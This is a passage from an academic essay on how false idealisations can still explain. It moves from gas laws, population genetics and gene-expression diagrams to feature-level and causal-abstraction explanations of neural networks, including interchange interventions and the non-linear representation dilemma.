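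On this account, a good idealised model is false only about factors that the procedure would have deleted. These factors may influence what happens, but not enough to change whether it happens, so a falsehood about them leaves the explanation intact. Strevens adds that stating the falsehood can be better than leaving the factor out, because readers can learn from it that a factor they might have expected to matter does not. For example, physicists who give gas molecules zero size, so that the molecules never collide, signal that collisions are irrelevant to Boyle's law, the rule that pressure and volume are inversely proportional at a fixed temperature.

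It takes some physics to see why the collisions are irrelevant. A molecule of mass m that crosses a box of length L at speed v hits the same end wall every 2L/v seconds. Each hit delivers a momentum of 2mv, so the molecule's average push on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V,

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed towards or away from that wall. At a fixed temperature Nm⟨v²⟩ is constant, so halving V doubles P. Real molecules collide with one another all the time. But when two identical molecules meet head-on, they swap velocities, and the wall receives the same blows as if they had passed through each other. Glancing collisions are more complicated, but at a steady temperature they too leave the overall spread of speeds unchanged. Collisions therefore affect which molecules hit the wall without affecting the pressure,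 with one exception. When two molecules swap velocities, the momentum jumps forward by about the width of a molecule. This matters only when molecules fill a noticeable share of the space.

### One mole of nitrogen

Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as arguably the front line of the debate about truth and understanding, and complain that confusion about the science has hampered that debate.

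The law is P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. As Jones notes in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, it is exactly true of gases made of point-masses that do not interact, move at random and collide only in perfectly elastic ways. No real gas is like this. The van der Waals equation corrects two of the falsehoods:

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a accounts for their attraction to one another, which lowers it. For nitrogen, b is about 0.0387 litres per mole and a is about 1.37 bar·litre² per mole².

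For one mole of nitrogen at 300 K (a warm room temperature) in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.9977 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 0.9971 bar, a difference of less than 0.1%. If the same gas is compressed to 0.06 litres at the same temperature, the ideal law gives 416 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 790 bar. The van der Waals equation is itself an idealisation and may not match a measurement at such a high density, but the ideal law is clearly no longer usable.

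The range in which the ideal law works can be calculated. For one mole, dividing the van der Waals pressure by the ideal pressure gives, when V is large,

1 + (b − a/RT)/V + b²/V² + …

At 300 K, a/RT is 0.0549 litres, so the bracket is 0.0387 − 0.0549 = −0.0162 litres. At 25 litres this makes a difference of 0.065%. The false assumptions cause little error as long as the volume is much larger than both b and a/RT. Since a/RT grows as the gas cools, the law also fails at low temperatures. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the ideal law for nitrogen at 300 K down to about 1.5 litres per mole, or up to roughly 16 bar, but someone who needs an accuracy of 0.01% can't use it even at 25 litres.

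With further compression, the two equations agree again, and at 0.131 litres both give 190 bar. This is a coincidence, because the space taken up by the molecules now adds about 80 bar and their attraction removes about the same amount. If the gas is heated to 400 K at this volume, the ideal law gives 254 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 280. Each extra degree raises the pressure by about 42% more than the ideal law implies, compared with under 0.2% more at 25 litres.

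A false model can correctly predict one state of a system but be wrong about what would happen if someone changed it. Woodward's interventionism requires an explanation to be right about the effects of such changes. At 0.131 litres, the ideal gas law therefore predicts the pressure at 300 K but does not correctly explain how the pressure depends on temperature.

### Potochnik on causal patterns

Potochnik observes in *Idealization and Many Aims* that any event has a great many causes, often interacting, while people can use and understand only fairly simple patterns. Idealisations help because they let scientists set some causes aside to represent the effects of others. Scientists can then represent a causal pattern, which is a regular dependence that holds over a limited range of conditions and may have exceptions even within that range.

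One event can fit many patterns. If someone leaves a can of hairspray in a car on a hot day, the pressure in the can rises roughly as the ideal gas law implies. The can is also part of a greenhouse effect, since sunlight enters through the car windows more easily than heat radiation leaves. Someone interested in the can will want the first pattern, and someone interested in why parked cars get so hot will want the second. Potochnik holds that a person understands an event by grasping a causal pattern that the event embodies and that bears on what the person wants to know. Grasping the pattern includes knowing roughly where it stops holding.

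Whether an idealisation is acceptable therefore depends on its purpose. Population biologists often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a trait is. This assumption is good for studying how natural selection affected a trait, but would be absurd in a study of drift. If the aim is to describe every important influence on the trait, the assumption is acceptable only if drift was not important.

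Strevens could accept much of this, but he and Potochnik disagree about causes that did make a difference. Suppose that natural selection alone would have raised the frequency of a trait from 50% to 60%, but it reached 63% because some carriers happened to have unusually many offspring (drift). Drift isn't needed to explain why the trait became more common, so both philosophers can accept an explanation of that fact that uses a model with an infinite population, which has no drift. But drift did make a difference to the trait's reaching 63%. On Strevens's account, the model misrepresents part of the explanation of that figure. Potochnik thinks the model can still explain selection's role in the outcome, as long as drift didn't overwhelm selection. Similarly, Potochnik would use the ideal gas law to explain a pressure that differs somewhat, but not too much, from the one it predicts.

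Potochnik seems right that scientists explain things in this way, but such explanations support a weaker conclusion. The infinite-population model justifies saying that selection pushed the trait towards 60%, but not that selection accounts for the result. A reader who doesn't know that the modeller removed a real cause could easily draw the stronger conclusion.

The Lotka–Volterra equations raise a difficulty for Strevens's stricter view. They describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, and biologists apply them to very different species. Lions and zebras are physically so unlike spiders and flies that an explanation covering both pairs violates the similarity requirement. Strevens replies that biologists can take for granted whatever mechanism makes each pair fit the equations, and explain the rest. He considers such an explanation legitimate, but thinks it would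 be deeper with the mechanism filled in. Potochnik answers in *Explanation and Understanding* that leaving out such mechanisms improves an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some support to Strevens here, since it is puzzling that one rule holds for such different systems, and one naturally wants to know why.

### Elgin and the value of falsehood

Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that we often understand things because of them, rather than in spite of them. One example, taken from Potochnik's work, is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the neck of water is much longer than it is wide, so physicists treat it as a line and ignore gravity. The equations then have a solution, which shows that different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin thinks that if a computer could solve the full equations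 for every drop, including gravity and the exact shape of the tap, we would be less likely to notice that gravity is irrelevant or that the same pattern occurs in other liquids, because the details would hide both facts.

The theory behind this is that a model works like a paint sample. A sample card has a size, a weight and a price, but a customer uses it only for its colour. Similarly, a diagram of the Earth's orbit usually shows a long, thin ellipse, though the real orbit is almost circular. The diagram correctly shows that the orbit is an ellipse, but a reader would be wrong to infer the orbit's proportions from it. Anyone using a model has to know which of its features apply to the real thing.

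Scientists keep the ideal gas law even though they have more accurate equations, such as the virial equation. The series in the nitrogen example is the start of that equation, and physicists can make it as accurate as they like by adding terms. Elgin replies that extra terms suggest to the reader that they matter, so including irrelevant ones makes the gas harder to understand. This is a good reason for explaining with the simple law, but we still need the correction terms to work out when they are irrelevant, because we can't tell from PV = nRT alone that it fails for nitrogen at 0.06 litres.

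Elgin is closer to Strevens than to Potochnik on whether an idealisation may falsify real difference-makers. Potochnik also thinks that Elgin expects too much coherence among the models that scientists accept. Elgin and Potochnik disagree less than this suggests, since Elgin also holds that a model's adequacy depends on its purpose and accepts models of the nucleus that are inconsistent with each other.

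Other philosophers resist the idea that falsehood contributes to understanding. According to Potochnik's survey of the debate, Christopher Pincock and Insa Lawler hold that idealisations help us reach an explanation but are not part of it, so the explanation itself can consist of truths. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding requires believing an explanation that is approximately true. Potochnik replies that if truth were the only goal, scientists ought to replace idealised models whenever more accurate ones become available, and they often don't. Both sides still require some accuracy. Potochnik thinks we can know that a gas embodies the pattern in the ideal gas law even though the law is not strictly true of that gas. If the gas did not embody the pattern, the law would not explain its behaviour.

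### Falsehoods about the causes themselves

The falsehoods discussed so far mostly concern factors other than the main causes. Love and Nathan argue that biologists also misrepresent the causal relations that are meant to explain the phenomenon. Their example is gene expression, in which a cell copies a gene into RNA and uses the RNA to make a protein. The standard diagram shows a single molecule, a transcription factor, attaching to the DNA near a gene, with arrows leading from there to the RNA and the protein.

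This picture is false in several ways. The site binds a complex of many molecules, and a single molecule does not normally make the difference to whether the gene switches on. A particular complex doesn't either, because if it were missing, another of the same type would take its place. Complexes also keep falling off the DNA, so switching on the gene takes a succession of binding events. The difference comes from the concentration of the transcription factor relative to that of a repressor, a molecule that blocks the gene. If the gene needs three times as much factor as repressor, it stays off at a ratio of two to one, but the diagram looks the same at both ratios.

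This is a problem for philosophers who hold that a mechanistic explanation must show how a mechanism actually works. Biologists already know about the concentrations and still use the diagram, which counts against calling it a sketch that they will complete as they learn more. Other philosophers of mechanism say that a good explanation should leave out unnecessary detail. That justifies leaving things out, but the diagram misstates what makes the difference. Love and Nathan point out that the captions describe a molecule binding and that the diagram contains no information about ratios, which makes it hard to read the single molecule as shorthand for a concentration.

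Love and Nathan's own solution is to treat the diagram as one of several models. Models based on concentrations describe the process more accurately, while the diagram is more general and applies to many genes whose details differ. Biologists understand gene expression by comparing the models, without expecting one to replace the others. Love and Nathan concede that inconsistent models can't all be true, so we should be more cautious about inferring the structure of the world from any one of them.

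The solution seems incomplete without specifying which causal conclusions each model supports. The diagram correctly implies that supplying plenty of transcription factor to a cell that has none will tend to switch on the gene. But an experimenter who used it to predict the effect of removing one bound molecule, or of changing the ratio from 3:1 to 2:1, would get the wrong answer. The diagram therefore represents a real causal pattern, but one less detailed than the diagram itself, and a biologist can't identify the limits of that pattern just from having several models.

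### Models that are distorted throughout

Collin Rice rejects an assumption that many of these defences share, that a model's accurate parts can be separated from its inaccurate ones. He argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided this way and are better understood as distorted throughout. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes a standard view on which idealisations are harmless because they distort only what is irrelevant. The test is to remove the false assumption, or replace it with a true one, and see whether the predictions change much. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, calls the general approach the decompositional strategy. It requires us to separate the contributions of the real system's relevant features from everything else, as well as the accurate parts of the model from the inaccurate ones.

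A scientific explanation can depend on an assumption known to be false, as explanations of phase transitions such as boiling do. Statistical physics derives the properties of a substance from a sum over its possible states, with a term e^(−E/kT) for a state of energy E. For a finite number of particles with finitely many states, this sum changes smoothly with the temperature T, so the theory contains no sharp transition. Physicists get one by assuming that the number of particles is infinite. No real substance has infinitely many particles, but without this assumption they lose the sharp transition they set out to explain.

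The nitrogen example contains a smaller version of the same problem. At 0.131 litres, correcting only for the size of the molecules would raise the calculated pressure from 190 to 270 bar, and correcting only for their attraction would lower it to about 111 bar. Tested alone, each idealisation would seem serious, yet correcting for both leaves the calculated pressure unchanged. So we can't always judge the idealisations in a model one at a time.

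Rice's alternative relies on universality, the fact that very different systems can behave in the same way on a large scale. Magnets and fluids, for example, behave alike near their critical points, the temperatures at which some of their phases stop being distinct. Physicists use renormalisation to show that most physical details make no difference to this behaviour, though some do, such as the number of dimensions. If a distorted model belongs to the same universality class as the real system, it will show the same large-scale behaviour, so scientists can learn about the system from the model without matching them part by part.

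Luo and Chua (2026) respond to scepticism about whether scientists can check idealisations by removing them. They agree that philosophers' standard account of this process is itself too idealised. But they argue that physicists have looser ways of doing it, within a model, between models or through measurement, and that these can still justify using a model to draw conclusions about the world. This seems right for phase transitions. Physicists can't observe an infinite sample, but they can calculate what happens in larger and larger finite ones and see how the smooth curve approaches a sharp one.

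Rice's objection rules out defending idealised models simply by sorting their statements into true and false and checking that the false ones are unimportant. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, likewise argues that idealisations can explain even if they are not harmless and removable. But neither argument makes every distorted model explanatory. Renormalisation is a demanding piece of physics, and without it or something comparable, the claim that a model and a real system belong to the same class would be unsupported.

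### What a successful idealisation needs

These cases suggest three conditions on an idealised causal explanation. First, modellers must specify which pattern the explanation is meant to capture, because the same false assumption can be harmless for one pattern and make the explanation fail for another. Assuming an infinite population is suitable for studying selection but useless for studying drift. At 0.131 litres and 300 K, the ideal gas law gives the right pressure but the wrong dependence of pressure on temperature.

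Users of an idealised model must also know, at least roughly, the range in which the pattern holds and how much error they can accept. This knowledge usually comes from outside the model. In the nitrogen example, it came from the van der Waals equation, but it could also have come from measuring the pressure at many volumes.

Finally, there must be a reason why the falsehood is harmless within that range. A model of a thin gas can ignore collisions between molecules, for example, because the collisions leave the spread of speeds unchanged. Accurate predictions are not enough, since errors can happen to cancel. The theories differ over which reasons are good enough. Strevens requires that the falsified factor make no difference to what we are explaining. Potochnik also allows the factor to be a real cause, provided it is incidental to the pattern and not too strong. Rice would accept a demonstration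 that the model and the system belong to the same universality class.

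## The view that features are idealisations of real causal patterns

A feature-level explanation could be partly false and still identify the causes of a network's output, if its falsehoods are idealisations of the kind scientists rely on. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) makes this argument for an older and simpler type of explanation. We can extend the argument to features, but it has to be stronger, because feature-level explanations make claims about a network's internal parts that the simpler type does not.

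### The rationalisation objection

Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that explains a single decision by experimenting with the input. Suppose a network rejects a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary or a different amount of debt, and records the network's decision on each. It then fits a weighted sum to these decisions, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. If salary has a large weight, LIME lists salary as important to the decision. In one case, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers used LIME to discover that it was relying on snow in the background.

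Critics object that such explanations are mere rationalisations. Babic and colleagues say these explanations give people only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons given may not be the ones that produced the decision. As Fleisher reconstructs the objection, LIME's weighted sum computes a different function from the network's and sometimes gives a different answer, and an explanation with both faults probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that LIME has both faults but denies that they prevent understanding, since idealised scientific models have them too.

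The ideal gas law is one such model. Another explains why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own meals. Biologists treat the sharing as a repeated game between two players, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real bat population fits this description, but the model shows how sharing can benefit the sharer in the long run.

To tell an idealisation from an ordinary mistake, Fleisher looks for the benefits that defenders of idealisation describe. LIME's weighted sum is simple enough to understand. Greying out the background of a cat photo signals that the background makes no difference to the label. Ignoring very large changes to a loan application keeps the focus on changes that applicants could make. These benefits are not conclusive, since a bad model can also be simple. Fleisher therefore expects a good model to predict well too.

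One objection is that nobody can know whether a simple model has found a network's real causes when nobody understands the network. Fleisher replies that scientists also know bat evolution and the climate only through models. Fleisher also admits that competing methods often disagree about which inputs mattered to a decision, and that successful uses may be rare. The reply therefore answers the objection in principle but doesn't show that any particular explanation is correct. Fleisher also accepts less evidence than researchers can get, since they can intervene on a network in ways they can't intervene on bat evolution.

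### From LIME to features

LIME describes how a model's output depends on its input, but not the steps in between. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, however different they are inside. LIME therefore can't show whether a network reached "Austin" through Texas or from memory, which is what the Dallas study was designed to find out.

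Fleisher does not apply the defence to internal features. To apply it there, we need to match parts of the explanation to parts of the network, and the explanation has to be right about what happens when we change those parts. We also need to say what pattern the explanation represents, over what range, and why its falsehoods are harmless within that range.

In the Dallas case, the pattern could be that Haiku's answer depends on an internal condition that varies with the US state in question. If a researcher replaces this condition with the one that a Californian city produces, the answer should change to "Sacramento". This claim is weaker than the one in the full diagram because it does not require "Texas" to have exactly one direction, or the listed features to be the only ones involved. The range could be prompts that name a US city and ask for the capital of its state, with features at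 the strengths such prompts normally produce. This would exclude holding a feature at ten times its maximum.

Overlap between features could be harmless because few of them are active at once. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. If k other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with the reading of one feature is therefore about √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, this is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always separates a feature that is present at strength 1 from one that is absent. With 1,000 active features, the interference is about 0.5, and the threshold would wrongly detect an absent feature roughly one time in six. This estimate is only a rough guide for trained networks, whose feature directions are not random. For example, if the features for "Texas" and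 "Oklahoma" have similar directions, they will interfere with each other much more than the estimate predicts.

The reconstruction error could also be harmless because it is too small to change which answer the model prefers. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the features give "Austin" a score 6 points above its only rival's, and the reconstruction error never changes this lead by more than 2 on any prompt in the range. The lead then stays between 4 and 8, and the probability of "Austin" stays between about 98.2% and 99.97%. An explanation of why Haiku preferred "Austin" can therefore ignore the error, but an explanation of the exact probability cannot. Strevens would require something like this guarantee, whereas Potochnik would tolerate an error that occasionally changed the answer, as long as the pattern still largely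 held.

A rough label can be harmless too. If the "Texas" feature also fired on cowboy hats, its label would be false in general but might cause no errors on questions about state capitals. Any of these reasons could be wrong for a given network, so the defence depends on testing them.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes the defence precise by specifying when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. A causal model here is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others, so both a neural network and a short algorithm qualify. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. In the more general version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues develop, an intervention can also change the rule in other ways.

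Let L be the network and H the simple model. We need a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and a second map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the simple model, and run that. The two routes must end in the same place.

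In an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. The network stores the inputs in two neurons, but rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both inputs.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

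The simple model has two internal variables, A₁ and A₂, which copy the inputs, and its output is 1 if both are 1. The map τ undoes the rotation:

A₁ = 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂ and A₂ = 0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂,

where y₁ and y₂ are the values of the neurons. Now give both models the inputs 1, 1 and set A₂ to 0. In the simple model the output changes to 0. In the network, the corresponding intervention moves the neurons from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.94, −0.34). The output again changes to 0, and τ translates the new state as A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 0, so the two routes agree.

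Suppose instead we set only the second neuron to −0.34. The neurons are then at (1.28, −0.34), which τ maps to A₁ = 1.32 and A₂ = 0.12. The simple model has no such state, so it makes no prediction about this intervention. Both neurons are polysemantic, and the variables that explain the output are directions that combine them.

A rotation loses no information, because we can reverse it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that such lossless redescriptions combine with other exact transformations, so a simple model that abstracts a network also abstracts the redescribed network. Most useful explanations, however, discard detail. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, and we ignore any low-level variables outside these groups.

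*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In a small network built by hand, two neurons receive the first pair, coded as numbers a and b. One computes a − b and the other b − a, and both turn negative results into zero. If the objects match, both neurons are at zero; otherwise one is positive. The high-level variable "the first pair match" ignores how large the positive value is.

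Discarding detail can make an explanation better. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, if the "Texas" features lead to "Austin" whenever their strength is above some level, it is wrong to cite their exact strength as the reason for the output.

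When researchers trained a network on the pairs task instead of building one by hand, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. The method they used, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting it until interventions on the rotated activations have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that SAEs and distributed alignment search both produce linear features, whose values come from projecting an activation onto a line.

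The theory fits SAE features less neatly. A dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so nobody can set all its features at will. For instance, the dot products of any activation with the three arrows used earlier to illustrate superposition add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. A high-level model in which all three can be switched on at once therefore includes an intervention that is impossible in the network. The model can still be useful if it excludes such combinations, but this further limits its range. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the goal of SAEs as finding a causal abstraction of the network, although the usual training loss does not test whether they have found one.

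### Measuring an imperfect match

An exact abstraction leaves things out, but everything it implies about the interventions it covers is true, so it is not an idealisation. Because feature-level explanations of large models are not exact, their defenders need a theory of approximate abstraction.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a measure of how closely a simple model matches a network under interventions. A researcher chooses how to score the difference between the state the simple model predicts and the state the network reaches, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores, for example by averaging them. If the result meets a chosen standard, the simple model is an approximate abstraction of the network.

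They give the example of an adding machine and a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. We translate from the machine to the model by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 + 13, the true total rounds down to 20, and the model also gives 10 + 10 = 20. For 17 + 18, the true total rounds down to 30, but the model still gives 20. The model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Its average error is 4.5, its largest error is 10, and it is exactly right 55% of the time. It is always right for numbers whose last digits are below 5.

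A claim that one model approximates another therefore means little unless it specifies the range and the standard of accuracy. An idealised causal explanation has to specify both as well. The formula does not include the reason the errors are harmless, which for the adding machine is that small digits never carry into the tens column. Someone who knew only that the simple model had passed a thousand tests would not know whether it would pass the next one.

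The usual measure for neural networks is interchange-intervention accuracy. A researcher runs the network on a source input, records the activations that supposedly correspond to a high-level variable, and patches them into a run on a different, base input. The researcher then makes the same swap in the simple model. The accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree. Each patched value comes from a real input, so it is one the network can reach in that part, although it may still form an unusual combination with the rest of the activations. The measure compares only the final outputs, so a high score does not show that every intermediate variable was right.

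For the Dallas explanation, a researcher could write one prompt for each of the 50 states and swap the "state" features between every ordered pair of prompts. In each of these 2,450 tests, the explanation predicts the capital of the source state. If 2,205 answers matched, the accuracy would be 90%. The published swaps are a few tests of this kind, some with features at unusual strengths. A complete set would show much more about how widely the pattern holds.

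### What it adds to explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that complete access to a brain would not be enough to explain how someone thinks. Researchers already have such access to neural networks but lack a useful way of dividing them into parts. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some lossless redescription of the network. People can use such an algorithm to work out, in terms they understand, what would have happened if things had been different. They can also use it to control the network, because they can change each high-level variable without changing the others.

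They also use the theory to explain how an internal part can represent something. Like Millière and Buckner, they require that the part be able to misrepresent, which gives an unexpected argument for idealisation.

Suppose a network follows the pairs algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as matching and gives the wrong answer. We could write a second algorithm that includes this exception and matches the network perfectly. But under the second algorithm, the network has made no mistake, because its internal variable is doing what it is supposed to do. We can say that the network answered wrongly because it misrepresented the objects as matching only if we prefer the first algorithm, which is less accurate. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the first may also be more explanatory because it is simpler, and because a habit of attributing simpler algorithms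 may lead to better predictions.

This is a good reason to keep some idealised explanations even when more accurate ones are available. It is strongest when there are few exceptions. If a network departed from the algorithm on a third of its inputs, calling every departure a mistake would begin to look like a way of protecting the algorithm from the evidence.

### Any algorithm in any network

Everything so far depends on the map between the network and the simple model, and a strange enough map can make almost anything match. For example, a circuit for the pairs task might compute whether the first pair match, D₁, and separately compute the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects, without computing whether the second pair match as an intermediate step. But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair match, so we can redescribe the circuit by keeping D₁ and replacing D₂ with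 "D₁ equals D₂". This loses no information, and the redescribed circuit is the original algorithm, with a variable for each pair.

The circuit requires strange interventions. To make the first pair count as different while leaving the second alone, we have to set D₁ to false and also rewire D₂ so that it is true exactly when the second pair differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit implements the algorithm.

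Philosophers have worried about this sort of thing for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping is allowed between physical states and the states of a program, claims that a system implements a program become trivial. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve causes and effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that for neural networks this is not enough. They prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

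- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers interventions that patch in values from other inputs, such as interchange interventions. Roughly, the result holds because each activation contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. When values are patched in, the map can then produce an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. In that case, the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

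Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps could be learned. They compared three kinds: one that uses the neurons as they are, one that rotates or reflects the activations, and one that is itself a small neural network with an exact inverse. On the pairs task, the linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer of a trained network, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer represents the comparisons in a simple form. But the non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

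Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. In the test sentences, two people such as Juana and Kristi find something, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, of which only the larger ones learn the task. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model has no learned mechanism for choosing the right name, so the accuracy must come from the map.

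High interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an algorithm. Researchers can confirm almost any algorithm if they allow every map, but they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly if they allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say there is no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

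Two of their results make the problem less serious. One candidate algorithm for the pairs task copied the first object into a variable, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were not powerful enough. So the theorem does not mean that researchers can find a match for every algorithm in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how hard the maps were to learn, but this was much more true of the copying algorithm than of the others. The more important result is that the non-linear maps for the language models failed to generalise to test sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

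### What justifies linear maps?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They keep a permissive definition of implementation but deny that every algorithm a network implements in this sense explains what it does. People want explanations that also apply to cases they have not tested. A child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, if the child can tell the arrows apart. An explanation in terms of parts the network really uses should likewise apply to new inputs, but a contrived one probably won't.

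This supports restricting the maps, but not necessarily to linear ones. One argument for linear maps is that the next MLP starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so each of its neurons can read a variable stored along a direction in a single step. If a variable is stored in a more complicated form, later layers have to do extra computation to extract it. But networks can do some of this computation. For example, if two properties have perpendicular directions, no single direction in their plane shows whether exactly one of them is present, yet one MLP can compute it. And even if a variable is easy to read, the network may not read it.

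The experiments also give linear maps some support. As the largest Pythia model tested learned to name the right person, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, while the most complex non-linear maps were nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis intuitively attractive, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so some of their accuracy may come from the maps rather than the model.

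A restriction to linear maps still allows a high-level variable to correspond to several directions at once. If a model stores the days of the week in a circle, a linear map can pick out the plane of the circle and treat the position in it as one variable. This example would rule out only the stronger claim that every variable has a single direction. Some small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, do store variables non-linearly. They encode a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of a vector and its identity by the vector's direction, so symbols at different positions overlap like the layers of an onion. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues would rather leave the choice of units open and treat each proposal as a hypothesis to test.

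Requiring an explanation to generalise seems better than requiring it to be linear, because generalisation is a direct test and linearity is at most a sign that the explanation will pass it. Researchers could fit a map using prompts about 40 states and see whether it predicts the effects of swaps among the other ten. They could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model. If that map did equally well, the first map's success would be no evidence of a learned mechanism. Researchers who train probes already use a similar control, measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

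Explanations that use SAEs have some protection from the dilemma. The SAE learns its dictionary before anyone proposes an algorithm, so training cannot fit the features to one, as it can when a researcher learns a map for a particular hypothesis. But researchers then choose a few features from millions, label them and group them by hand, which gives them another way to fit the explanation to an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one map between a given network and a given algorithm. A group of features chosen because it gave the right answer for Dallas should therefore also give the right answers for cities that weren't used to choose it.

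## The views that the idealisation fails or that many sets of features will do

Fleisher defended explanations such as LIME's by comparing them to the ideal gas law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher considered what these methods aim to do but not whether they succeed. Some idealisations fail, and we need a way to tell which. Other philosophers question the assumption, common among Fleisher's critics, that a network has one correct set of parts for an explanation to approximate.

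### Successful and deceptive idealisations

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travels no more than 5 kilometres, but they let nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the assumption. The false assumption mattered because people wanted to compare roads with farms, and it affected that comparison. Sullivan concludes that falsehood alone can't have been the problem, since the ideal gas law is also false.

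Sullivan proposes evaluating an explanation method in stages. Researchers should first decide what the explanation is for. They then need a type of idealisation that suits this purpose, a rule for testing whether the method meets the standards of that type, and evidence that the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. An idealisation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

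Most methods try to pick out the few factors that made a difference to a decision, so Sullivan provisionally judges them as minimalist idealisations. One possible rule is that the explanation must give the same output as the network for every input. But two models can agree on every output for different reasons. A stricter rule, closer to Strevens's account, concerns the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If b is the network, X is the full set of inputs and I is the set of supposedly irrelevant ones, the rule requires

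b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ I.

The "elimination" rule requires that removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant inputs leaves the decision unchanged. It applies to one decision at a time, so an explanation can pass for one loan applicant and fail for another. Researchers could relax either rule by requiring it to hold only with a certain probability. That may be enough for someone looking for bugs, but a rejected applicant may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

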